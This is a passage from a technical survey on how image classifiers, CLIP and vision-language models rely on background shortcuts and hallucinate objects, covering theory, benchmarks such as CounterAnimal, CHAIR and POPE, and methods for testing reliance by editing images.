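More training does not always help, because a large model can get the conflict cases right without learning the core feature. Suppose each training photograph also has details of its own, such as a stain on the tablecloth, which add a feature of strength 10 that occurs in no other photograph. If the common cases are so numerous that memorising them does not pay, they force w_core = 1 − 3w_back. Each conflict case then falls short of a margin of 1 by 6w_back, and a weight of 0.6w_back on its own details makes up the difference. With m conflict cases, the sum of squares to minimise is:

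(1 − 3w_back)² + w_back² + 0.36·m·w_back²

The minimum is at w_back = 6/(20 + 0.72m), where m is the number of conflict cases in the training data. Memorised details don't help classify a new conflict case, so its margin is 1 − 6w_back, which is negative when m is 22 or less and positive when m is 23 or more. With 22 or fewer conflict cases, the classifier labels every training photograph correctly, including those of sad guests at parties, but mislabels a new photograph of a sad guest at a party.

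Nagarajan and colleagues generalise this reasoning with a geometric account. They observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by their core features, probably because larger collections contain more hard examples. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many common cases and fitting only the few conflict cases by other means. For linear classifiers, they proved bounds on the background weight that depend on how much smaller the weights can be. Under these bounds, the background weight grows as conflict cases become rarer and shrinks towards zero as they become as numerous as the common ones.

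*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found the same outcome in a linear classifier, even though a perfectly reliable core feature was available. Training had not stopped early, since the loss was about one billionth, but the classifier still used the shortcut for the common cases and overfitted the rest. The paper attributes this to training's tendency to maximise the margin. This tendency removes reliance on the shortcut in the noise-free model, but can sustain it when the classifier is able to memorise examples.

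In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated cows and camels with a background cue that was right 90% of the time and easier to learn than the animal. When the examples had no unique details, the classifier first used the background and then switched to the animal. When each example had unique details, the classifier memorised the examples where the background was misleading and never switched.

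If memorising is the problem, it may be worse in larger models. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths to tell blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. They gave every combination of hair colour and gender equal weight in training. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% in its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit every training image had error rates above 60%. When they instead discarded most of the common cases, a large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on everything. This supports the explanation, because the shortcut is less useful in training when there are fewer common cases.

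### Noisy core evidence

The discussion so far assumed that the core feature always predicts the label correctly. When it doesn't, a correlation with the background adds information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on such a correlation can lower the error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Longer training does not remove this reliance, because the best solution for those data includes it.

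In a simulation, Sagawa and colleagues made the core features much noisier than the background features and had the two agree in 90% of the examples. Large models had a worst-group error rate of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Increasing model size no longer raised this error when the researchers replaced the background features with pure noise, or when the core and background features disagreed as often as they agreed. Noise in the core features therefore mattered only in combination with the imbalance.

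### Simplicity bias

Unlike a linear classifier, which is given its features, a neural network has to build them from pixels, and some take more building than others. A patch of blue is enough to suggest water, but recognising a gull requires combining the shapes of its beak, wings and legs. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them.

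*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one data set, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet when one of these networks was trained on the photographs alone, it told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

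They also gave networks a simple cue that was right 95% of the time and several complex features that were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%. This is closer to the case of the balloons and the face than the digits are, because here the networks relied on the less accurate cue.

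The results may overstate how extreme the bias is in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the digit and photograph also never conflicted during training, so nothing in the data penalised the simple rule. The bias is not always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that performance tends to be higher when the strength of the bias suits the task.

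Nonlinearity seems to make the problem more persistent. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed little excess reliance on the more available feature, which is consistent with the two-feature model, where the strong cue gains only a temporary lead. They found that adding a single nonlinear layer produced excess reliance and that further layers increased it.

### Newer theory

The accounts from 2020 left open whether a nonlinear network would recover from an early shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, answered this for a small network where the core rule is whether two inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, whereas the shortcut is a single input that usually matches it. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses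 learning of the core rule. If conflict cases are rare enough, accuracy on them falls towards zero, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the core rule without the shortcut.

With a larger, fixed share of conflict cases, the simulations ended differently. These cases eventually reduced the weights on the shortcut, and some neurons learned the core rule while others kept the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported that separate groups of neurons learn the two, and that the shortcut persists after a network has fully learned the core features. A model that answers most conflict cases correctly may therefore still contain the shortcut.

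Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where it fails:

total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × cost of corrections per example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule for faces takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the rule for balloons. If the balloon rule is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the rule for faces gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 photographs. If the balloon rule is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 photographs. With no conflict cases, the balloon rule needs no corrections, and its description stays shorter for any number of photographs.

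Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits and found that networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted amount of data (r = 0.98 across their settings). More data can also do harm, because networks may start to use subtler shortcuts. When they added faint watermarks that were complicated but highly predictive, networks relied on the digits at medium amounts of data and on the watermarks at larger ones. A very large dataset may therefore stop a model from relying on crude background cues but lead it to rely on subtle ones.

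### Large pretrained models

These theories concern classifiers trained on fixed labels, not models such as CLIP. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined whether larger CLIP-like models are less prone to shortcuts. It tested 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on pictures of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds. Each picture also contained an object typical of one setting, such as a traffic light or a cow. The models had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups.

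| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, pasted cars |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better in their worst group. In comparisons where only the size of the image encoder changed, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 cases and fell in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This effect is milder than the harm Sagawa and colleagues found in classifiers, and it does not support a general rule that larger models rely more on backgrounds. High ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, which ranged from 31.2% to 86.4% among three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85%.

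The benefit of more data fits the theory of Marty and colleagues, but the choice of data also seems to matter. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% in their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, although the two averages cover different model designs. They also compared only finished models, without following any through training, so their test cannot show which of the mechanisms above is at work.

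## From the image encoder to the written answer

CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. In each training step, it receives a batch of images with their captions and has to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. The background can help with this task much as it helps a classifier choose between two labels.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

For a batch of N pairs, let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j. The *contrastive loss* for image i is:

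loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / (exp(s_i1 / τ) + … + exp(s_iN / τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training lowers the average of this loss and a corresponding loss for matching each caption to its image.

The loss depends only on how far an image's own caption scores above the other captions in the batch. Any feature that widens this gap lowers the loss, whether it comes from the object or from its surroundings. Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs includes a photograph of a polar bear on snow, and ten of the captions, including the right one, describe snowy scenes. An encoder that recognises nothing has a loss of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 on this photograph. Recognising the snow narrows the choice to ten captions and cuts the loss by two thirds, to log 10 ≈ 2.3, and the encoder needs to recognise the bear only to remove the remaining third. If the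 batch contained no other snowy scene, also recognising the bear would not lower the loss any further.

Encoding the snow is not itself a mistake, since some captions mention it. The trouble starts when the phrase "polar bear" also moves closer to snowy images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analysed this in a simplified model with linear encoders, where images and captions both carry one feature for the animal and one for the background. They replaced the loss above with a simpler one, the scores of mismatched pairs minus those of matched pairs, plus a penalty on large weights. The weights that minimise it are proportional to the covariance between image features and caption features. It follows that a caption naming only the animal gives an image a score proportional to:

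Var(animal) × animal feature + Cov(animal, background) × background feature

Snowy images therefore score higher for the text "polar bear", even though the word "snow" isn't in it. The increase is larger when bears and snow are more strongly correlated in the training data.

Wang and colleagues proved that if the correlation is nearly perfect and the background signal is strong enough, such a model gets at least about half of the conflict cases wrong. If the animal feature's noise is as large as its signal, and the background feature has twice that signal and half that noise, their formulas give at least 66% errors on conflict cases and at least 98% accuracy on the other cases. The theorem assumes that the animal feature is the noisier of the two, so some of this reliance on the background would also help an ideal learner on data like the training data.

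They also trained CLIP further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training images. When the colours changed, the contrastive loss gave no notable advantage over ordinary classifier training, even if the captions named the colour. Similarly, naming the exact shade hardly helped in Xue and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits.

### CounterAnimal

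Wang and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for such shortcuts in real photographs. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wild species, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy for an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, the researchers put the pictures with the background where it was most accurate into an "easy" group and those with the background where it was least accurate into a "hard" group. The set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

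The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. The table gives overall accuracy for this model and some others. ViT-B is a smaller image network design than ViT-L, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
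|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to form the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first row probably overstates the problem, because the researchers formed the groups from that model's own errors, and some of those errors were due to chance. The other CLIP models are better evidence, and their smallest drop was 9.4 points.

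Models trained on ImageNet labels mostly had smaller drops than CLIP models with the same image network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to the cues in CounterAnimal, which contrasts with CLIP's advantage on earlier tests. How the test images were chosen may explain much of both results. Earlier test sets typically drew on the failures of ImageNet models, which favoured CLIP, while CounterAnimal draws on the failures of CLIP. The comparison suggests that the two kinds of training produce different shortcuts, but it cannot show which produces more. *From What to How* (2025), which used other distracting images, found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers.

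### How much of the drop comes from the background

The easy and hard photographs show different individual animals, so they may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the background caused the whole drop. They cut out each animal with a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects, and placed it on grey. If the background were the only cause, the two groups should then have been equally easy. For a ViT-L/14 CLIP model, the drop shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained after the background was removed.

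The method used the correct label to choose among the possible cut-outs, but choosing without the label gave almost the same drop, 8.8 points. Rubinstein and colleagues also enlarged each cut-out to fill the frame, so some of the improvement may come from the animal's larger size.

*Concept Regions Matter* attributes even less to the background. Its method clusters similar patches of an image, hides one cluster at a time from the encoder's summary of the image and records how much the score for the predicted class falls. If the important patches lay mostly outside the animal, the researchers counted the error as background-driven. By this measure, the background accounted for 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

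These findings are compatible. Most of the score for "cheetah" may come from the spotted coat, which also raises the score for "jaguar", while the grass adds the small amount that puts "cheetah" ahead. The method would then attribute the error to the animal, although changing the grass would correct it. Its percentages therefore probably underestimate how often the background changes an answer.

Waterbirds gives a cleaner comparison because the same birds appear on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. This reliance on background must come from CLIP's pretraining, not from the 95% pairing in the Waterbirds training set.

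### Larger models and several cues at once

Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in larger CLIP models. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the largest model. More data made little difference for ViT-B/16, which had a drop of 20.9 points when trained on the smaller LAION-400M. The study of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues seems to contradict both findings, because worst-group accuracy on its images of pasted cars rose with the amount of training data but not with the number of parameters.

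Sarridis and colleagues see a trend across three tests. Besides ImageNet and the cars, which have two misleading cues, they used the celebrity hair-colour task, where gender is the only one. Its rank correlation with the number of parameters was 0.48, between the 0.68 for ImageNet and the 0.05 for the cars. These tests differ in much more than the number of cues, so results within the car test are more informative:

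| What conflicts with the type of car | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The city or country scene | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| The object pasted beside the car | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models did better almost as consistently when only the scene conflicted as when nothing did. This agrees with the results on CounterAnimal, where only the background differs by design. The link between model size and performance weakened mainly when the neighbouring object was misleading. The 0.05 figure also depends on wording, since it rose to 0.19 when the researchers described the cars with 80 sentence templates instead of one.

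The encoder's access to detail also seems to matter. In matched comparisons, widening the patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on the cars by 6.8 points on average. *Concept Regions Matter* found that shrinking the object in edited pictures roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors in most of the models it tested. Both results fit Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour the features that are easiest to extract.

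### How a language model builds on the encoder

Developers typically train the image encoder and the language model separately before joining them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). They then train the combined model on captioned images, and finally on questions and instructions about images.

A language model cannot recover details that the encoder has discarded, but it can use some that are lost in CLIP's overall score, because it usually receives separate numbers for each patch instead of one summary of the picture. For the sad party guest, the numbers for the patches covering the face may still indicate sadness. However, the encoder mixes information between patches, so those numbers may already reflect the balloons.

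The language model has also learned from text which words are likely to come next. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the text alone makes "fork" likely, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the text makes "fork" four times as probable as "carrot", and the image evidence favours "carrot" by three to one. If the model combined the two by Bayes' rule, "fork" would still be more probable, by four to three. If the image evidence favoured "carrot" by twenty to one, the model would write "carrot".

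The example comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), but the odds are invented. A captioning model wrote that a plate held broccoli and a fork when there was no fork. The researchers compared it with two other models. One predicted objects from the image alone and suggested a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone and suggested "fork". Among the captioning models they tested, those that hallucinated more also made more errors of the kind the text-only model would make.

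### Counting objects that are not there

A *hallucination* is a statement about something that the image does not show. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which counts hallucinated objects in captions by comparing them with human labels and human captions for the same images. It covers 80 kinds of object and has two versions:

CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

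CHAIR per caption = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

In 2018, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% across captioning models. The rate generally rose when the test images combined objects that had not appeared together in the training captions. For one model it rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, as one would expect if the model had learned which objects usually appear together.

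Li and colleagues applied CHAIR to five early models built on large language models. When they asked for "a short caption", 32.7% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". Longer captions offer more chances for an error, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. The extra text may strengthen the model's predictions about what comes next, or the model may run out of visible objects to mention.

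Four of these models tended to hallucinate objects that often appear with those in the picture. In images with a dining table, 56–66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. But 42–55% of all hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in the collection, so much of the table's apparent effect may reflect a general tendency to hallucinate common objects.

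Li and colleagues designed POPE to separate these effects and to avoid the influence of caption length. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

- *Random* questions ask about any absent object.
- *Popular* questions ask about absent objects that are common in the collection.
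- *Adversarial* questions ask about absent objects that often accompany the objects present.

Objects that often appear alongside others, such as chairs, also tend to be common in general, so comparing adversarial with popular questions shows the effect of co-occurrence better than a single score does. Several early models failed simply because they answered "yes" to nearly every question. On the random questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 95.4% of the time and reached an accuracy of 54.4%. Such answers give little information about a model's associations, which also complicates the link between word pairs and LLaVA's "yes" answers described earlier.

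Researchers still use both tests. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) computes CHAIR on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), where length matters even more. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) supplements POPE with questions about another collection of photographs. These ask about three absent categories for each one present, so a model that always answered "yes" would score only 25%.

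*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) summarises ORIC, a 2025 benchmark that places objects in unexpected scenes. Models recognised these objects less well and hallucinated absent objects that would have suited the scene.

### Inferring a scene from one object

Vilas and colleagues studied the reverse inference, from an object to its scene. If a model infers a kitchen from a stove, it might then infer a sink that is not there. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts. They showed each object, either in its photograph or alone on a grey background, to two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3.5. The models had to choose the scene from the eight kinds, classify it as indoors or outdoors, and choose the object's name from eight options.

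| Accuracy | LLaVA-1.5, full picture | LLaVA-1.5, object alone | InternVL3.5, full picture | InternVL3.5, object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 96.2% | 58.6% | 97.0% | 53.4% |
| Object | 62% | 71% | 91% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy in each case. Given only the object, the models also distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes with 93.8% and 85.0% accuracy. Many of their wrong answers about the scene were reasonable. When the researchers counted any scene in which the object occurred in their collection as correct, accuracy from the object alone was about 85% for both models.

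Objects that occur mainly in one kind of scene were the most informative. An increase of one standard deviation in P(scene | object) about doubled the odds of a correct answer. Inferring the scene from the object is reasonable when the rest of the picture is grey, and it shows that the models have learned which objects go with which places. Removing the surroundings from the same pictures improved object recognition in LLaVA but worsened it in InternVL.

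The models often got the scene right even when they got the object wrong. LLaVA chose the correct scene in 65.6% of cases when it had identified the object correctly and in 41.8% when it had not. For InternVL, the figures were 60.4% and 31.0%. The wrong options for the object were typical of the other seven scenes, so the models were not confusing objects from the same scene, such as two kitchen appliances. Vilas and colleagues infer that the models process scenes and objects along partly separate pathways.

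Their measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion, at least for broad categories. Signals for the specific scene were present in the image patches from the first layer of the language model, while signals for "indoor" or "outdoor" appeared late in InternVL and hardly at all in LLaVA. However, even within a single pathway, a patch of green texture could suggest a forest without any leaf being identified. A stronger test would be to disable the parts that carry scene information and check whether the model can still recognize objects.

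### Which stage contributes how much

To find out whether errors start in the encoder or in the language model, researchers can change one stage and keep the other fixed, or test a stage on its own:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different encoder | How far errors follow the encoder |
| Same encoder, different language model or classifier | How far errors arise after the encoder |
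| Same question without the image | What the language model expects from text alone |
| Simple classifier on the encoder's output | Whether the core evidence is still available |

CounterAnimal shows that reliance on the background can arise without a language model that writes answers. Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 by having it choose among 20 classes, and its accuracy fell from 40.1% on the easy photographs to 30.1% on the hard ones. They list this 10-point drop beside larger ones for CLIP, but the CLIP figures match those from the test with 1,000 classes, so the comparison does not show that adding a language model reduces reliance on the background.

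Qu and Xie's comparison of two encoders in LLaVA does not separate the effects of the stages either, because both encoders may have learned the same associations from web data. A better test would compare two encoders trained on the same objects but with opposite pairings of object and background.

The stage after the image encoder can change how much a model relies on the background, even when the image features stay the same. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that robustness to misleading cues dropped significantly when researchers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a simple ImageNet classifier on its output.

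Rohrbach and colleagues' captioning models also shared an image network. A model that received an averaged summary of the image hallucinated in 17.7% of its captions, while one that could attend to separate regions did so in 8.4%. When the researchers trained the second model to maximise a standard caption-quality score, its rate rose to 13.6%, although its image network and design stayed the same. These models were small by today's standards, but the comparison shows that the training objective for the text can affect how often a model hallucinates, as can its access to the image.

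Text-only tests show what a language model could contribute to an answer, without showing how much of that it uses when an image is present. Vilas and colleagues gave the language models underlying LLaVA and InternVL only the name of each object. These language models chose a plausible scene in 79% and 94% of cases, compared with about 85% for the full models when shown the object. Most associations between objects and scenes can therefore be learned from text, so finding them in a full model's answers does not show whether they came from text or images.

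It may not be possible to attribute separate shares of the error to the encoder and the language model. In the fork example, the same expectation from text causes an error when the image evidence favors the right answer by three to one, but not when it does so by twenty to one. Either a better encoder or a weaker expectation would correct the caption. An experiment that pairs several encoders with several language models could measure this interaction. It would need images that conflict with the expectation but still show the right answer clearly.

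## Testing reliance by changing the picture

A researcher can test whether a model relies on the background by changing the background and leaving the core evidence alone. This doesn't require knowing which stage of the model is responsible. But an edit rarely changes only one thing. For example, cutting out a party guest may also leave a visible edge around the hair and remove the shadow on the wall.

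### Four kinds of edit

To replace a background, a researcher marks the outline of the object (its *mask*), cuts the object out and pastes it into another scene. If the model's answer changes, the output depends on something the edit altered, which could be the scene, the edge of the object, the lighting or the object's size. The model may still rely on the background if its answer stays the same, because the new scene might favour that answer too, or the probability of an answer such as "happy" might have dropped from 95% to 55% without changing the answer.

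If a model fails when the background is removed and the object is placed on a plain surface, either the original scene contributed to its success or the model performs poorly on objects against blank backgrounds. Even if the scene did contribute, the test cannot show whether the model used it as a shortcut or for sound inference. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 image models on cut-out objects. Accuracy was about 12–16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with little difference between black, white and random-noise backgrounds.

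The opposite edit removes the object and keeps the background, so the correct answer to "Is there a boat in the image?" changes from "yes" to "no". If the model still answers "yes", the water may be enough to produce that answer. The model might also say "yes" to almost everything, so the researcher needs to ask about boats in scenes without water too. When a model has to choose from a fixed list of objects, "boat" is a reasonable guess from the water. In Bersch and colleagues' test, six representative models picked the missing object from 1,000 classes in 13.3% of cases on average. Models can evidently use background information, but this figure does not show how much they rely on it when the object is visible.

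Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, use predictions from context alone to correct a model's judgements of sarcasm and sentiment. They subtract a multiple of these predictions from the prediction for the full input. They choose the multiple by testing values on separate data, because context affects predictions differently on its own than it does alongside the core evidence.

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the background or only in the core evidence. SpuriVerse contains generated pairs, and some tests of action recognition swap the person in a video. The answer should stay the same if only the background differs, but change if only the core evidence does, as with a smiling and a crying guest at the same party. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 197 pairs in which an edit changed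 a count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A small open model, Qwen-3B, answered correctly for 138 of the unedited images, and for 131 of those it gave the same answer after the edit, when it was wrong. This shows that the model made little use of the core evidence, but not what it used instead. It probably used its knowledge of the animal rather than the background.

### Four measures

Researchers summarise such tests in several ways:

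accuracy gap = accuracy on matched backgrounds − accuracy on mismatched backgrounds

rate of changed answers = pairs whose two answers differ / all pairs

background-following rate = mismatched images that receive the background's usual answer / all mismatched images

causal effect of the background = average of [score(object, background A) − score(object, background B)]

The score is the probability the model assigns to one chosen answer, such as "happy". Subtracting the scores for the same object on two backgrounds cancels out differences between objects. The result is the causal effect of the background if the edit changes only the background.

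The accuracy gap can hide reliance on the background. If a new background turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the gap is zero although 20 answers changed. The rate of changed answers counts all 20, but it also counts changes unrelated to what the background depicts, such as those caused by a rough edge left by the edit. The background-following rate is more specific, because there is no obvious reason for such an edge to push a model towards the answer that suits the new scene.

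### Allowing for the edit itself

Suppose a model has to decide whether a picture shows a cow or a camel, and a researcher has 100 photographs of cows in pastures. The researcher cuts out each cow and pastes it into a desert. As a *control edit*, they also paste each cow into a different pasture, taken from another photograph of a cow. The control picture is edited in the same way but still has the usual kind of background.

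| Invented results for 100 cows | "Cow" (right) | "Camel" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 94 | 6 |
| Pasted into another pasture (control) | 86 | 14 |
| Pasted into a desert | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy is 24 points lower on the desert pictures than on the originals. Pasting the cows into another pasture already lowers accuracy by 8 points, so the change to a desert accounts for the remaining 16.

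The control edit also changes some individual answers. Suppose 28 answers differ between the original and desert pictures, and 10 between the original and control pictures. Subtracting 10 from 28 does not give the number of cows for which the desert changed the answer, because the 10 cows affected by the control edit need not be among the 28. It is better to compare each cow's two pasted pictures directly. If 22 of these pairs have different answers, with 19 cows recognised only in the pasture and 3 only in the desert, the accuracy gap is again (19 − 3)/100, or 16 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points.

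This calculation assumes that pasting hurts performance equally in both scenes. If a dark cow's edge stands out more against sand than against grass, part of the 16 points comes from the edge. The calculation also assumes that the new pastures are as strongly associated with cows as the old ones. If they are less typical, the control pictures are harder than they should be, and the 16 points understate the effect of the background.

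With only two possible answers, the background-following rate in the desert is the same as the error rate, 30%. The comparison figure is the 14% of control pictures that the model labelled "camel". A longer list of answers would be more informative, because errors caused by pasting alone would probably be spread over horses, dogs and sheep, whereas errors caused by the desert should tend to be "camel".

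Researchers who use image generators need a similar control. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), the generator that edits the test images also redraws the ordinary ones without changing the correct answer, so both sets of images come from the same generator.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied the pasting control to ImageNet photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. They made seven edited versions of the set. Three hide the object, and one shows it on a black background. The other three paste it onto a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class on the list.

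The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, the image network used in the Waterbirds experiments, after two kinds of training.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

With the control in the middle row, the gap is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Without it, the two networks would seem about equally dependent on the background, with drops of 19.9 and 20.7 points. Across all the networks in the study, the gap was about 6–14 points after training on ImageNet and 13–22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger size explained much of the difference.

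These gaps may understate how much the models rely on backgrounds. Penguins and parrots both count as birds, so a background from the same class can still be wrong for the particular animal. Comparing against the control then subtracts the effect of losing some helpful context, along with the effect of cutting and pasting.

For 87.5% of the objects in ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues also found a background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched a large pool of backgrounds for each object. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes.

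They also estimated that a network trained on a smaller nine-class image set needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. These were images the network classified correctly with their original background but not with a random one. The same network lost 12 points of accuracy when backgrounds were swapped for others from the same class, so the editing itself probably accounts for part of the 35%.

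Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The loss may come partly from the artificial look of the training pictures and partly from the missing context.

### Grading the mismatch

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the object or doesn't. Bersch and colleagues instead measure the degree of mismatch. They removed the original object from photographs, filled the hole (*inpainting*), and pasted in objects from 918 ImageNet classes, some similar to the original object and others very different. Two classes count as similar if ten trained classifiers recognise them by similar features. The main experiment used 953,862 pictures.

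Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It dropped by an average of 14.5 points from the closest to the most distant objects, with a range of 9–19 points across models. CLIP followed the same pattern as the classifiers. Pasting alone cannot explain the decline, because every picture in the comparison contains a pasted object. The drop was still 9.9 points after adjusting for placement, size, and the general difficulty of each object and background.

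The decline depends on how one defines distance. Distances based on CLIP's text encoder or on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, gave curves of a different shape. Although accuracy fell with distance on average, it rose for a smaller group of backgrounds, often human-made settings.

Bersch and colleagues looked inside one network and found some errors in which many patches still indicated the right object but the network's summary of the image did not. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five answers. At greater distances, the main change was an increase in errors where few patches indicated the object, so the first kind of error does not explain most of the decline.

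### Causal-HalBench

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that write answers by replacing one object in a photograph and asking about the others. Suppose a photograph shows a person on skis. For the question "Are there skis in this image?", the skis are the core evidence and the person is a background cue. If the model recognises the skis less often after a bear replaces the person, it was relying partly on the person to answer.

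The researchers started from photographs in MSCOCO. For each object to be replaced, they picked another object in the picture as its companion and listed the objects that most rarely appear with that companion. Google's model Gemini chose a suitable replacement from the list, and an image generator drew it into the picture. After removing poor results by hand, they had 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 questions. They report three measures:

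- the drop in accuracy on the companion object, which is present in both versions
- the rise in accuracy on absent objects that often accompany the object they removed
- the share of replacement objects that the model fails to recognise

The table gives the results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Companion object, original → edited | Absent objects, original → edited | Replacements missed |
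|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 90.9% → 86.4% | 81.1% → 82.2% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% → 85.6% | 75.2% → 85.4% | 7.4% |
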